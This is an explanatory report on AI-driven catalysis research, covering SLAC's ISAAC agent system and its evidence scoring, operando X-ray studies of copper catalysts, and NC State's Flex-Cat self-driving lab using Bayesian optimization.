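The process starts with a common schema, a format that specifies the facts each record must contain and the names and units to use for them. Once a result from any of the facilities is in this format, the agents can use it together with all the other results. The team has not made the format public, but an example from electrochemistry shows why one is necessary.

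A voltage means something only relative to a reference electrode, and laboratories use different ones. At 25 °C, chemists convert a reading against a common type of silver chloride electrode to the hydrogen scale as follows:

E(hydrogen scale) = E(silver chloride) + 0.197 + 0.059 × pH

In a bicarbonate solution with a pH of 6.8, a reading of −1.6 volts converts to about −1.0 volts. Two laboratories that record −1.6 and −1.0 may therefore have run the same experiment. Software that compared the raw numbers would wrongly find a large difference, and it could correct the mistake only if the record included the reference electrode and the pH.

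A schema can't remove real differences between laboratories, though. SLAC researchers had four laboratories test the same catalyst, which converts carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide. They concluded that AI models need highly reproducible data, so scientists have to pay close attention to their methods and conditions (Stanford, 2026). This warning applies to ISAAC because it depends on pooling results from different places, although the study didn't test ISAAC itself.

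In an invented example, one laboratory measures a Faradaic efficiency of 60% for catalyst X and another measures 50% for catalyst Y. If both then test a third catalyst and get 55% and 45% respectively, X's 10-point advantage could come entirely from the equipment. Testing shared reference samples takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong rule could do, but someone has to plan the tests before the measurements start.

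### Explanations, tools and verdicts

Once the evidence is in place, an agent plans a line of inquiry and proposes several competing explanations, each with a required list of observations that would refute it. Suppose a copper electrode makes more ethylene after an hour of use than at the start. A little oxide might have survived on the surface and be helping to join carbon atoms, or the surface might have become rougher and now expose more of the sites where carbon atoms join. Spectra that showed no oxide while the electrode kept making ethylene would refute the first explanation, and a surface that had stayed smooth would refute the second.

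The agent then uses specialized tools. One type analyses spectra, for example by finding the mixture of known materials that best reproduces a measured curve. A good fit with 90% metallic copper and 10% oxide supports the oxide explanation, provided the error is well under 10 percentage points.

Another type does first-principles calculations, which start from the laws of quantum mechanics and don't need measurements of the catalyst. A typical result is the energy with which a surface binds a molecule:

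E(binding) = E(surface with molecule) − E(bare surface) − E(free molecule)

A negative value means the molecule sticks. The molecule can sit in many places and at many angles, so the software has to repeat the calculation for each arrangement and keep the lowest energy. With standard methods, a single arrangement can take about two days of computing. Twenty arrangements on each of three possible surfaces would take 120 days if run one after another, so the agent's choice of calculations matters a good deal.

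The remaining tool searches the digitized literature.

Language models can get arithmetic wrong and can give different answers to the same question, which is a good reason to leave calculations to conventional software. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026) describes CatDT, another team's system, in which one agent coordinates eight specialized ones. The agents leave every calculation of a physical quantity to scientific programs that always return the same output for the same input. CatDT takes 5 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor to get from a material to a prediction of how its surface will perform. It works with simulations, while ISAAC is supposed to work with measurements as well.

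An agent can get a correct result from a tool and still draw the wrong conclusion if it chose the wrong question. For example, it could request a calculation for bare metal when the working surface has an oxide film on it, as the metals on Trasatti's volcano plot did.

ISAAC turns a tool's output into a verdict for or against an explanation, and every verdict has to cite the measurement, calculation or paper behind it. A chemist can then trace a conclusion back to its sources, but someone still has to check whether the cited paper supports the verdict.

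### From verdicts to a confidence

The verdicts change a confidence score for each explanation. SLAC says the score follows from the cited verdicts under one fixed standard, but doesn't give the formula. The numbers below illustrate Bayes' rule, the textbook method for this kind of calculation, but ISAAC's own scoring may work differently.

For two explanations, A and B, the rule is:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

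Suppose explanations A and B start at even odds, 1 to 1. If a result is four times as likely under A as under B, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80% confidence in A. If the next result is half as likely under A as under B, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the confidence to 67%. The final odds don't depend on the order of the results or on which explanation anyone prefers.

Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent of each other under each explanation. Suppose two spectra each favour A by 4 to 1. Treating them as independent gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability. If the second is a new analysis of the same data, it adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

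Most real cases lie in between. For example, a measurement might come out positive 80% of the time if A is true and 20% if B is true, and half the time a second measurement might merely repeat the first, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty calibration. Two positive results then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72 under A, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12 under B. The ratio is 6, so the confidence should be 86%. Treating the measurements as independent would give 94%, which puts the chance of error at 6% when it is really 14%.

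This looks like a serious risk for a system that draws on measurements, calculations and literature, because the three overlap. Scientists often interpret a spectrum by comparing it with computed ones, so spectral and computational evidence can depend on the same approximation. Papers and textbooks also repeat each other. If software counted five reprints of Trasatti's volcano as five independent four-to-one results, its confidence would reach 99.9% from a single data set. To avoid this, ISAAC would need to record where each piece of evidence originally came from, and the citations might make that possible. Whether the scoring corrects for such overlaps is not public.

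An explanation can also score high when every explanation on the list is poor. If A gave the observed result a 4% chance and B gave it 1%, A would again be four times as likely and get 80%, even though both had predicted something else. The refuting observations should help here. If the result is among the observations that would refute A, it counts against A however badly B did, and the agent or the chemist has a reason to look for a third explanation.

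### Asking for another measurement

When the evidence is limited, the agents can request a new measurement and add the result to the existing evidence. The same arithmetic shows which measurements are worth making. If A predicts a positive result with 90% probability and B with 10%, a positive result would raise the confidence in A from the 67% above to 95%, and a negative one would lower it to 18%. In an experiment where the predictions are 60% and 40%, the confidence would end up at 75% or 57%, which would leave the question open.

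A less informative experiment can be the better choice if it is much easier to run. The more informative one might need a week at an X-ray source that many other groups also want to use, while a chemist could run the weaker one ten times on a laboratory bench in an afternoon. Those ten repeats would settle the matter only if they were independent.

SLAC lists "agent-run experiment" as a source of evidence, alongside measurements, calculations and literature, so it evidently plans for agents to carry out some experiments themselves. It is unclear which instruments they can operate today, or whether a person has to approve each run.

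Scientists direct the work and judge which conclusions hold. They can also suggest hypotheses, challenge a verdict or move the inquiry to another question. The system weighs a scientist's suggestion on the same evidence as an agent's, so seniority shouldn't raise a score. A chemist may still reject an explanation that scores 90%, and probably should if it relies on a measurement they know to be unreliable.

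This division of work is cautious, but the system loses much of the speed automation could provide while it waits for a person's judgement. A team that wanted an autonomous version would have to decide which judgements to hand over to the system. Letting it choose the next voltage within safe limits seems harmless, but letting it declare a mechanism refuted is riskier because every later experiment would rest on that conclusion.

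### What the team has shown so far

This description of ISAAC comes from its developers. They don't appear to have published its code, a paper on it or a test of its performance, though they may have presented results at meetings. The system exists in some form, with a repository for the shared evidence and a platform where the agents run. Both are open only to the team and selected DOE-funded projects, but other DOE-funded researchers can ask to take part.

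Sokaras makes the strongest public claim about ISAAC in Stanford's *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation*, a SLAC feature from June 2026, saying that with it "we can now reason across the entire body of evidence at once" and that this speeds up discovery. The feature gives no example of a mechanism that ISAAC has identified and no figure for how much time it has saved. That is not a serious failing for a project about a year old, but the claim of faster discovery has no public evidence behind it yet.

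It would be useful to test whether ISAAC's confidence scores are accurate. If it gave 80% confidence to each of 50 unrelated explanations, about 40 should be right. If only 30 were, the scores would almost certainly be too high, because a system with accurate scores would get 30 or fewer right only about once in a thousand such tests. Ten explanations would be too few to judge by, since the same system would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

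Finding 50 suitable questions would be difficult. Chemists still disagree about many mechanisms, so there is often no agreed answer to compare with ISAAC's. The answers to settled questions are in the literature that ISAAC searches. The testers could hide the relevant papers, but the underlying language model may have been trained on them. Unpublished measurements would be the safest material, and six national laboratories should have plenty.

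It would also help to know which parts of ISAAC matter. CatDT's developers ran 12 prompts several times each, with and without instructions they had written for the AI. In a similar test of ISAAC, two groups of chemists could work with the same data and tools, but only one group would have the agents. The number of experiments each group needed to reach the right explanation would be a much better measure of ISAAC's value than the length of its citation lists.

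### ISAAC and the October project

There seems to be no public statement that the October project will use ISAAC. The two share a leader, a lead laboratory and at least two other laboratories, and they address the same kind of question. Sokaras describes ISAAC's challenges as selectivity, efficiency and durability, which are close to the activity, selectivity and stability in the October project's title.

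ISAAC's access rules would allow the October project to connect to it, since the ISAAC team can admit other DOE-funded projects. SLAC says the October project aims to link AI reasoning directly with experiments, and this link is the part of ISAAC with the least public information. If the new team builds on ISAAC, most of the new work would probably go into this link, so that an agent can request a measurement on a real catalyst and get the result back without a long wait.

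## Watching a copper catalyst at work with X-rays

A catalysis loop at SLAC would probably get much of its data from the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource (SSRL), the laboratory's source of intense X-rays. An April 2025 experiment on copper gives a good idea of what those data look like. Dimosthenis Sokaras, who leads both ISAAC and the October project, ran it with Junko Yano of Berkeley Lab. People planned the measurements in advance, so the experiment wasn't a closed loop.

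The experiment was part of the Liquid Sunlight Alliance, the solar-fuels programme that probably also supplies the starting point for the October project. DOE set up the alliance in 2020, and it includes more than 100 scientists, according to Berkeley Lab (2025). They come from Caltech, SLAC, Berkeley Lab, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the University of Oregon and the University of California's Irvine and San Diego campuses. Copper interests them because it is the only element known to turn carbon dioxide into molecules with two or more carbon atoms in useful amounts, but it does so inefficiently and wears out quickly.

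### How X-rays reveal the state of an atom

In a synchrotron, electrons circle a ring at almost the speed of light. Magnets bend their path, and electrons give off light whenever they change direction, as Collins explains in *Synchrotrons, the Swiss Army knives of science*. At these speeds, much of the light is X-rays. SSRL's ring is 234 metres around, according to the lab's *SPEAR3 Accelerator*, so each electron circles it about 1.3 million times a second. Operators add electrons every five minutes to keep the beam steady. SSRL has 33 experimental stations, so many groups can work at once.

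X-ray absorption spectroscopy measures how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays as their energy increases. Absorption falls gradually, then jumps when the X-rays have just enough energy to knock an electron out of an atom's innermost shell. This jump, called the absorption edge, occurs at a different energy for each element, near 8,979 electronvolts for copper and 8,333 for nickel. A scan across the copper edge therefore tracks copper even if the sample contains other metals. X-rays of this energy also pass through thin windows and thin layers of liquid, so the method works inside an electrochemical cell.

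The exact position of the edge depends on the atom's oxidation state, which is roughly the number of electrons it has lost to its neighbours. The oxidation state of copper is zero in the metal, one in the red oxide Cu₂O, and two in the black oxide CuO and the hydroxide Cu(OH)₂. An atom that has lost outer electrons holds its inner ones more tightly, so the edge moves to a higher energy, usually by a few electronvolts at most. *Advances in Oxygen Evolution Reaction Electrocatalysts via Direct Oxygen–Oxygen Radical Coupling Pathway* reports that the edges of ruthenium and manganese moved up steadily in one experiment as the voltage rose, a sign that both metals were losing electrons. The edge also changes shape, so chemists compare the whole curve with those of known materials.

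Above the edge, the absorption curve has small ripples known as the fine structure. The ejected electron spreads out as a wave, and neighbouring atoms reflect part of it. The reflected wave strengthens or weakens the outgoing one, depending on the electron's wavelength and the distance to the neighbour. In its simplest form, the ripple from one group of neighbours follows

ripple ∝ N sin(2kR + φ)

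where N is the number of neighbours, R their distance, k a measure of the electron's momentum (it grows with the X-ray energy) and φ a correction that depends on the elements involved. One full ripple takes a change in k of π/R. In metallic copper the nearest atoms are other copper atoms 2.55 ångströms away (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), so a ripple takes about 1.2 units of k. In Cu₂O the nearest atoms are oxygen at about 1.85 ångströms, and a ripple takes 1.7. Broad ripples therefore mean close neighbours. Real materials have neighbours at several distances, and the analyst has to separate ripples that lie on top of each other.

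### Why the catalyst has to be working

A copper electrode can change as soon as it leaves its cell. *Impact of Pulsed CO2 Electrolysis on Surface Structures and Product Distribution* reports Cu₂O in electrodes that had been converting carbon dioxide, but notes that the oxide might have formed in the air afterwards, so its presence does not show that it took part in the catalysis. When the Liquid Sunlight Alliance measured copper inside a working cell, X-ray spectroscopy showed that all the oxide was gone by −0.3 volts, before carbon dioxide conversion began. The Alliance's *Tracking Surface Evolution of CO2 Reduction Catalysts* (2021) reports that the active surface was metal.

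Measuring the electrode beforehand doesn't help much either. *Recognizing the Universality of Copper Reconstruction Via Dissolution–Redeposition* compared the same spots on several copper catalysts under an electron microscope and concluded that copper starts dissolving and settling elsewhere as soon as electrolysis begins. Plain foil only became rougher, while copper with a thick initial oxide film collapsed and re-formed.

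An operando measurement also records the catalyst's output, because performance changes with structure. In *Restructuring of Cu-based Catalysts during CO Electroreduction*, the share of electrons going into products with two or more carbon atoms fell from 47% in the first hour to 29% after five hours on electrodes made from 30-nanometre oxide particles, a decline that a spectrum from the first hour would do little to explain.

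### The copper experiment

*Thousands of tiny snapshots reveal the evolution of a copper catalyst* (Chui, 2025), SLAC's account of the work, presents it as a study of a catalyst that can convert carbon dioxide. The experiment examined what happens to copper when the power goes off, as it would every night in a solar-powered reactor, and did not convert any carbon dioxide. Without power, the voltage drifts to a level at which copper oxidizes, and repeated oxidation may shorten the catalyst's life.

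In *The electrode-electrolyte interface of Cu via modulation excitation X-ray absorption spectroscopy*, Garcia-Esparza, Li and colleagues (2025) deposited a 100-nanometre-thick copper film on a silicon nitride window that lets X-rays through. They pumped a potassium bicarbonate solution past the film at 10 millilitres a minute, having saturated the solution with argon to keep out oxygen so that any change in the copper would come from the voltage.

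Such a film is nearly 500 atomic layers thick, and only the outermost layer or so touches the liquid. An ordinary spectrum would therefore come almost entirely from copper that takes no part in the reaction. To remove this background, the team switched the voltage back and forth 1.3 times a second and looked for the part of the X-ray signal that changed at the same frequency.

The usual way to extract that part is to multiply the signal by a wave of the same frequency and average over the cycle:

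S(φ) = (2/T) ∫ A(t) sin(2πt/T + φ) dt

A(t) is the absorption at one X-ray energy, T is the length of the cycle (0.77 seconds) and φ shifts the wave earlier or later. Copper deep in the film doesn't respond to the voltage, so its A(t) is constant and the integral is zero. Random noise mostly averages out too. For copper that does respond, the φ that gives the largest result shows how far the response lags behind the voltage. A lag of 30 milliseconds is about 14 degrees of phase. The team could detect differences of less than 0.02% in the signal. One atomic layer holds about 0.2% of the film's copper, so the method can detect changes even when they affect only part of a layer.

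Each of the "snapshots" in SLAC's title combines readings from many voltage cycles. At each X-ray energy, the detector took 100,000 readings a second for at least six cycles, and the team averaged these into 5-millisecond steps, about 154 per cycle. Once they had covered the whole edge, they combined the readings from the same moment in the cycle into one spectrum. This method assumes that the copper goes through nearly the same changes in each cycle, so it can't capture an event that happens only once. The paper doesn't give a total number of snapshots to compare with Chui's "thousands".

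The team tried two voltage ranges. In the milder one, the voltage jumped from 0 to 0.5 volts on the hydrogen scale. About 40 ± 10 milliseconds later, a small amount of copper(II) appeared, which the team identifies as hydroxide on the surface. Cu₂O followed about 30 ± 10 milliseconds after that. By 200 milliseconds, Cu₂O made up 81% of the oxidized copper and hydroxide 19%. In the wider range, from −0.4 to 0.8 volts, the oxidation went further and was too fast to follow. Within 30 milliseconds, the oxidized copper had settled at about 49% hydroxide, 34% CuO and 18% Cu₂O.

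The order of events is more certain than the identity of the first product. CuO matched the early spectra very slightly better than hydroxide did, and neither reproduced a feature between 8,980 and 8,985 electronvolts. Garcia-Esparza and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose because their reference samples were bulk materials, while the atoms in a surface layer are in a distorted arrangement. They chose hydroxide because of small peaks in the electric current and because earlier studies had found it, mostly in much more alkaline solutions. Their choice is reasonable, but the X-ray data alone don't confirm it.

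The estimates also depended on the energy range the team fitted. Fitting only the lower part of the range raised the share of Cu₂O at 200 milliseconds from 81% to 88%. The 30-millisecond delay comes from this narrower fit, because the fit to the full range didn't reproduce the timing well. The Department of Energy's *Accessing Dynamic Electrochemical Interfaces* (2026) goes further than the paper when it says that the initial hydroxide "governs all subsequent transformations". The experiment showed that the hydroxide appeared before the oxide. To show that the hydroxide controls the oxide's formation, researchers would have to suppress the hydroxide and see whether the oxide still formed.

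It is also uncertain how far the result applies to a reactor full of carbon dioxide. In the alliance's earlier work, 20 to 30% of the copper surface rearranged into a different crystal face in carbon dioxide but not in argon. Switching the voltage may itself change the copper. The study of pulsed electrolysis found copper crystals of about 14 nanometres after a run at steady voltage and about 19 nanometres after one with one-second pulses. The modulation method switches the voltage faster, though over a different range, so a loop that used it on a real catalyst would need an unpulsed sample for comparison.

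A companion study shows how other evidence can narrow the possibilities. *The case of the missing copper species* (Tseng, 2025) recounts that in the 1970s the chemist Marcel Pourbaix predicted unusually durable, highly oxidized forms of copper. Alliance researchers first calculated the voltage and acidity at which one such form, CuOOH, should be stable. They then used the modulation method and found a new copper signal under those conditions. Finally, they shone visible light on the electrode to measure how its chemical bonds vibrate, and a new vibration appeared at high voltage where the calculations predicted it. CuOOH occurs when copper splits water to make oxygen, not when it converts carbon dioxide. But the same combination of methods could help tell hydroxide from CuO, since only hydroxide contains oxygen-hydrogen bonds.

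### How copper particles wear out

Another alliance study, published two months before the modulation paper, followed slower changes directly relevant to stability. In *Structural Transformation and Degradation of Cu Oxide Nanocatalysts during Electrochemical CO2 Reduction*, Lee, Acosta and colleagues (2025) used copper oxide particles 7 nanometres across to catalyse carbon dioxide reduction for an hour. They tracked the particles with small-angle X-ray scattering, which measures how X-rays spread out slightly when passing through a sample. Large particles spread the X-rays less than small ones do, so the pattern shows the particle sizes present.

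The particles grew in two ways. Whole particles moved across the surface, collided and merged. Small particles also dissolved and their copper settled on larger ones, a process called Ostwald ripening. Berkeley Lab reports that merging dominated for the first 12 minutes and ripening for the rest of the hour. Ripening contributed more as the team made the voltage more negative to drive the reaction faster, and at the most negative voltage it dominated from the start.

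Either process reduces surface area. If eight particles merge into one ball of twice the diameter, their total surface area halves. Lee and colleagues link the changes to a gradual fall in the production of ethylene and ethanol. Their X-ray absorption measurements also showed that the oxide had turned to metal before the particles began to rearrange.

Knowing the mechanism helps researchers choose a remedy. A support that holds the particles more firmly should limit merging, while an alloy or a coating that slows dissolution should limit ripening. The team found that spreading the particles on carbon with a thin polymer coating reduced both their rearrangement and their loss from the electrode.

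This is close to the kind of rule the October project is meant to find, because it relates operating voltage to the way a catalyst fails. But it covers only one material over one hour, and industrial use requires thousands of hours. It also seems to conflict with the electron microscope study, which describes dissolution and redeposition as the universal mechanism. The two groups used different catalysts and methods, so both could be right about their own samples. A loop could test this by running several kinds of copper under the same conditions and checking whether merging always comes first at mild voltages.

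### Beam Line 10-2 and the speed of a loop

In February 2025, X-rays first reached the experimental stations of the rebuilt Beam Line 10-2, SSRL's first beamline dedicated to catalysis. The copper team submitted its paper that month, so its data almost certainly came from another station. Beam Line 10-2 has one station for spectroscopy and one for scattering, the two types of measurement used in the copper studies.

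The beamline's main novelty is its monochromator, the device that selects a single X-ray energy. The beam reflects off two silicon crystals, and their angle determines which energy gets through. To scan from the copper edge to 1,000 electronvolts above it, the crystals turn by only about 1.3 degrees. Older monochromators turn them with gears and stepper motors and take about 90 seconds per spectrum. The new one has a motor that rocks the crystals directly, and it can record a spectrum every 50 milliseconds. The angle must also be accurate, because near the copper edge an error of a thousandth of a degree shifts the energy by 0.7 electronvolts, a sizeable part of a typical edge shift. To catch such errors, the beamline measures a reference foil along with every spectrum (Oncea, 2026, *SSRL BL 10-2*).

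Müller, Nachtegaal and colleagues (2016), in *Quick-EXAFS setup at the SuperXAS beamline for in situ X-ray absorption spectroscopy*, had already reached scan times of 10 milliseconds at a Swiss synchrotron. Beam Line 10-2 combines speed with a particularly intense beam. It needs the intensity because, with the same beam, a 50-millisecond spectrum collects about 1,800 times fewer X-rays than a 90-second one, which makes random counting noise about 42 times larger relative to the signal. Users can average many fast spectra to reduce the noise, but this lowers the time resolution. In March 2026 the team was still improving its detectors, which had trouble keeping up at the shortest scan times.

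Faster scans save little time in a loop that waits for the catalyst to settle after each change. Suppose the catalyst takes 5 minutes to settle at a new temperature and the analysis takes 3 minutes. The software would get through about 50 steps in an eight-hour shift with 90-second scans, and 60 if the scans were instant.

Speed matters far more when the catalyst is changing. In earlier work at SSRL, rhodium particles clumped together during carbon dioxide conversion, and the main product switched from methane to carbon monoxide. The 90-second scans detected these changes but were too slow to show how they unfolded. If such a change took a minute, one-second averages would give 60 data points, and software could lower the temperature halfway through to test whether the clumping stopped.

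That would require analysis within seconds. The beamline's software, CatXAS, processes spectra as fast as they arrive and matches them with the temperature, pressure and gas flow, but Oncea says users can relate the spectra to these conditions "within minutes". More advanced analysis during the experiment is a longer-term plan. For now, analysis would probably delay a loop more than scanning would.

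The modulation method can separate two events 30 milliseconds apart if the events repeat. The fast monochromator is too slow for that, even at 50 milliseconds per spectrum, but it can follow a change that happens only once, such as a catalyst's first minutes or its failure.

### Averages, beam damage and scarce beam time

An absorption spectrum averages over all the atoms of an element in the beam. If it shows 90% metal and 10% oxide, every particle might have a thin oxide skin, or one particle in ten might be oxide all the way through. These would behave very differently as catalysts. Modulation helps by removing the signal from atoms that don't respond. Small particles also help, because about a fifth of the atoms in a 7-nanometre particle are at the surface. Scattering or microscopy can show how the oxide is distributed.

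Different structures can also produce nearly the same spectrum, as hydroxide and CuO did. One remedy is to record only a narrow slice, about 1 electronvolt wide, of the X-rays the sample gives off. *A Perspective into Operando Methods for Probing Catalytic Interfaces* says this makes the spectrum's features much sharper. Software in a loop should also report every structure that fits about equally well, because automated analysis of X-ray diffraction data has produced errors by choosing one too readily.

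The X-ray beam can alter a sample. X-rays split water into reactive fragments that can oxidize or reduce a metal, and an intense beam makes this worse. To limit the damage, researchers weaken the beam, move to fresh spots or shorten the exposure. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes faster scanning at Cornell University's synchrotron that greatly reduces the need to weaken the beam for sensitive samples. An autonomous loop could check for beam damage by occasionally measuring a fresh spot and comparing it with the spot that has been in the beam. A difference would suggest that the X-rays had altered the sample. Without this check, the software might attribute beam damage to the catalyst and report a false rule about its stability.

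Beam time is scarce because many groups want it. SSRL's catalysis programme grew from six lead researchers in 2019 to more than 70 by 2025, and users must apply for time through a review process. Permanent gas lines at Beam Line 10-2 save some of that time because teams don't have to set up and dismantle their equipment for every visit. Small laboratory spectrometers are becoming more common, but *Materials Engineering for High Performance and Durability Proton Exchange Membrane Water Electrolyzers* notes that they are usually used to screen materials rather than to study them thoroughly under reaction conditions. An autonomous loop could run routine tests in an ordinary laboratory and use the synchrotron only when the remaining explanations predict different spectra.

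## Flex-Cat, an autonomous laboratory for catalysts

Flex-Cat is an autonomous laboratory for testing catalysts. Software plans its experiments, whereas people planned every measurement in the copper experiment. North Carolina State University (NC State) developed Flex-Cat with chemists at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and with Eastman, a chemical company that paid for the work and employs two of the paper's nine authors. The results were published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, Flex-Cat covers a whole closed loop by preparing catalysts, running reactions under high pressure, analysing the products and using the results to pick the next experiments.

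### A reaction with two possible products

The team tested Flex-Cat on hydroformylation, which adds carbon monoxide and hydrogen to a molecule with a carbon-carbon double bond. The product is an aldehyde, which companies turn into plastics, solvents and detergents. By 1995, the world's plants could already make about 6.6 million tonnes a year.

The starting material was propylene, a chain of three carbon atoms. The carbon atom from the carbon monoxide can attach to the end of the chain, which gives a linear aldehyde, or to the middle, which gives a branched one. The two contain the same atoms but have different uses, so a producer usually wants one more than the other. Selectivity here is the wanted aldehyde's share of the total, so a reaction that makes nine linear molecules for every branched one has a selectivity of 90% for the linear product.

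The catalyst is rhodium, dissolved in the same liquid as the propylene. Each rhodium atom carries ligands, molecules that attach to a metal atom and change how it behaves. Flex-Cat had 16 phosphorus-based ligands to choose from. Bulky ones usually favour the linear product, because they leave little room around the metal and a chain fits more easily when it is attached by its end.

Conditions matter too, partly because carbon monoxide competes with the ligand for places on the rhodium. At high carbon monoxide pressure, some of the rhodium loses its ligand, which then no longer influences selectivity there. The best ligand under one set of conditions may therefore not be the best under another, so the software has to search ligands and conditions together. With only three conditions and ten settings for each, 16 ligands give 16,000 combinations. Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments, about 4% as many.

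### Small reactors, many at a time

Flex-Cat runs its reactions in parallel in miniature sealed vessels. Each vessel appears to hold about 2 millilitres, because the team later checked the best candidates in a 20-millilitre reactor with ten times the volume.

From the amounts of the two aldehydes, the software can work out selectivity and turnover frequency:

turnover frequency = moles of aldehyde ÷ (moles of rhodium × time)

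If one micromole of rhodium makes 2 millimoles of aldehyde in half an hour, the turnover frequency is 4,000 per hour. This calculation treats every rhodium atom as an active site, which is reasonable for a dissolved catalyst but not for a solid, where most of the metal may lie below the surface.

NC State doesn't say how long the 680 experiments took, but Fast-Cat, an earlier machine from the same group, offers a rough guide. NC State's *AI-Driven Lab Speeds Catalysis Research* reports that in 2024 Fast-Cat tested six known ligands on 1-octene, a chain of eight carbon atoms. It ran 60 experiments on each ligand in five days, or one every two hours, which NC State compares with six months of conventional work. At that pace, 680 experiments would take about 57 days. Flex-Cat probably needed less time, since Fast-Cat had a single reactor. The team's *Autonomous Reaction Pareto-Front Mapping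 with a Self-driving Catalysis Laboratory* explains that gas and liquid flowed through that reactor in alternating segments to an instrument that separated and measured the products. Parallel reactors save time only if sample preparation and analysis can keep up.

### Bayesian optimization

*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov et al., 2026) estimates that researchers who optimize materials by trial and error explore less than 0.1% of the possibilities. A typical problem has 5 to 15 variables, and one experiment can take days or weeks. Closed-loop systems usually use Bayesian optimization to choose experiments when they can run so few.

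It combines a statistical model with a scoring rule. The model, or surrogate, predicts the result of each untried experiment and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The scoring rule, or acquisition function, combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a single score, and the loop runs the experiment with the highest score.

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar experiments give similar results. The arithmetic is short when there is only one measurement and its error is negligible. Suppose the model starts by predicting a result of m with uncertainty s everywhere, and the first test gives y. For an untested setting whose result has a correlation r with the tested one,

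new mean = m + r(y − m)

new uncertainty = s√(1 − r²)

As an invented example, suppose m is 50, s is 10, and a test at 100 °C gives 70. If the correlation with 105 °C is 0.9, the prediction there rises to 68 and its uncertainty falls to 4.4. If the correlation with the more distant 130 °C is only 0.3, the prediction there rises only to 56 and its uncertainty falls only to 9.5.

A simple acquisition function adds the uncertainty to the mean. Here are three untested options, again with invented numbers:

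| Option | Predicted mean | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| B | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 12 | 52 |

The loop tests B next, although A has the best prediction. A will almost certainly come out close to 60, so testing it would provide little new information, while B has a fair chance of beating A. C is even more uncertain than B, but its prediction is so low that it probably isn't worth testing. If B gives 50, the loop moves on to A. If B gives 70, the model also raises its predictions for similar options.

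*Process-constrained batch Bayesian approaches for yield optimization in multi-reactor systems* (Grimm, Paul and Chainais, 2024) gives the general form of this rule, which multiplies the uncertainty by a weight. With a weight of zero, the loop would always test the option with the best prediction and could get stuck on a mediocre recipe. In the example, the rule picks A for weights below 0.625, B for weights between 0.625 and 7.5, and C for weights above 7.5, so the choice of B is not very sensitive to the weight.

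Another common rule, expected improvement, scores each option by how much it would beat the best result so far on average, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the best result so far is 61 and the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 1.7 for B, 0.4 for A and 0.2 for C, so B again ranks first. In other cases the rules can rank options differently, and users have to choose a rule before they know which suits their chemistry.

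### Filling a whole plate

Flex-Cat uses a method its developers call hierarchical, plate-constrained Bayesian optimization. The name suggests that reactors on the same plate share some settings, probably including temperature or pressure, while the software can vary others for each reactor.

That makes the choice harder than picking the single best experiment. Suppose a plate has four reactors that share one temperature. At 90 °C, the four best options score 70, 50, 48 and 42, for a total of 210. At 110 °C, they score 62, 58, 56 and 54, for a total of 230. The plate at 110 °C is better overall, even though the highest-scoring single experiment is at 90 °C.

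Grimm and colleagues studied this problem for equipment in Lille, France, that has 16 reactors in four blocks. All 16 receive the same gas, each block has its own temperature, and each reactor holds its own amount of catalyst. In simulations based on data from this equipment, a method designed for such shared settings did better than existing methods.

The software also has to avoid filling a plate with near-copies of one promising experiment. The formula for the new uncertainty doesn't contain the result y, so before a test starts, the software can calculate how much that test will reduce the uncertainty of similar experiments, and lower their scores. In one method that Grimm and colleagues describe, the software picks the plate's first experiment by mean plus uncertainty and the rest by uncertainty alone.

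Ligands pose a different problem from temperature because they are discrete options with no values in between. A program can treat all 16 as unrelated and learn about each separately, or it can describe each with numbers, such as its size, so that a result for one ligand improves the predictions for similar ones. The second approach needs less data if the chosen properties are the ones that matter, but it can mislead if they aren't. NC State says that Flex-Cat's method handles both continuous and discrete variables, but doesn't say which approach it uses for ligands.

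### Two goals and a Pareto front

So far, each option has had one score to maximize, but Flex-Cat had several goals in each of its three campaigns. Suppose four recipes give these invented results:

| Recipe | Turnover frequency (per hour) | Linear share of product |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 60% |
| Q | 800 | 75% |
| R | 700 | 70% |
| S | 400 | 90% |

Q is better than R on both goals, so R is a poor choice for fast production of the linear aldehyde. Among P, Q and S, any option that is better on one goal is worse on the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one goal without doing worse on another. A company with cheap propylene and efficient separation equipment might choose P, and one that needs a pure product might choose S.

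A weighted average of the two goals would give one winner, but someone would have to set the weights before anyone knew what trade-offs the chemistry allowed. A loop can instead try to push the whole front outward. One measure of progress is the area under the front, drawn as a staircase. With P and S alone, the area is 1,000 × 60 + 400 × 30 = 72,000. Finding Q adds 6,000, while speeding P up to 1,020 per hour adds 1,200. A loop that maximizes the area would therefore favor finding Q over speeding up P, even though Q sets no record on either goal.

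Fast-Cat had to map such a front for each ligand, with yield and selectivity as the goals. Dawn Mason of Eastman said Fast-Cat more than doubled the range of outcomes for every ligand tested.

### What Flex-Cat found

Of Flex-Cat's three campaigns, one sought the branched aldehyde, another sought the linear one, and the third looked for flexible ligands, which can favour either product depending on the conditions. Flexibility is harder to search for because the software needs at least two results for the same ligand, ideally the two most extreme ones.

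Flex-Cat found combinations of ligand and conditions that raised turnover frequency more than 2.5-fold, but NC State gives no baseline for this figure. If, for example, the first plate averaged 400 per hour and the best recipe reached 1,000, the gain would be 2.5-fold, but the practical improvement would be only 11% if a chemist's standard recipe already gave 900. The best of several hundred experiments will also beat the average even if all of them are chosen at random. NC State's announcement doesn't compare the software with random selection or an experienced chemist.

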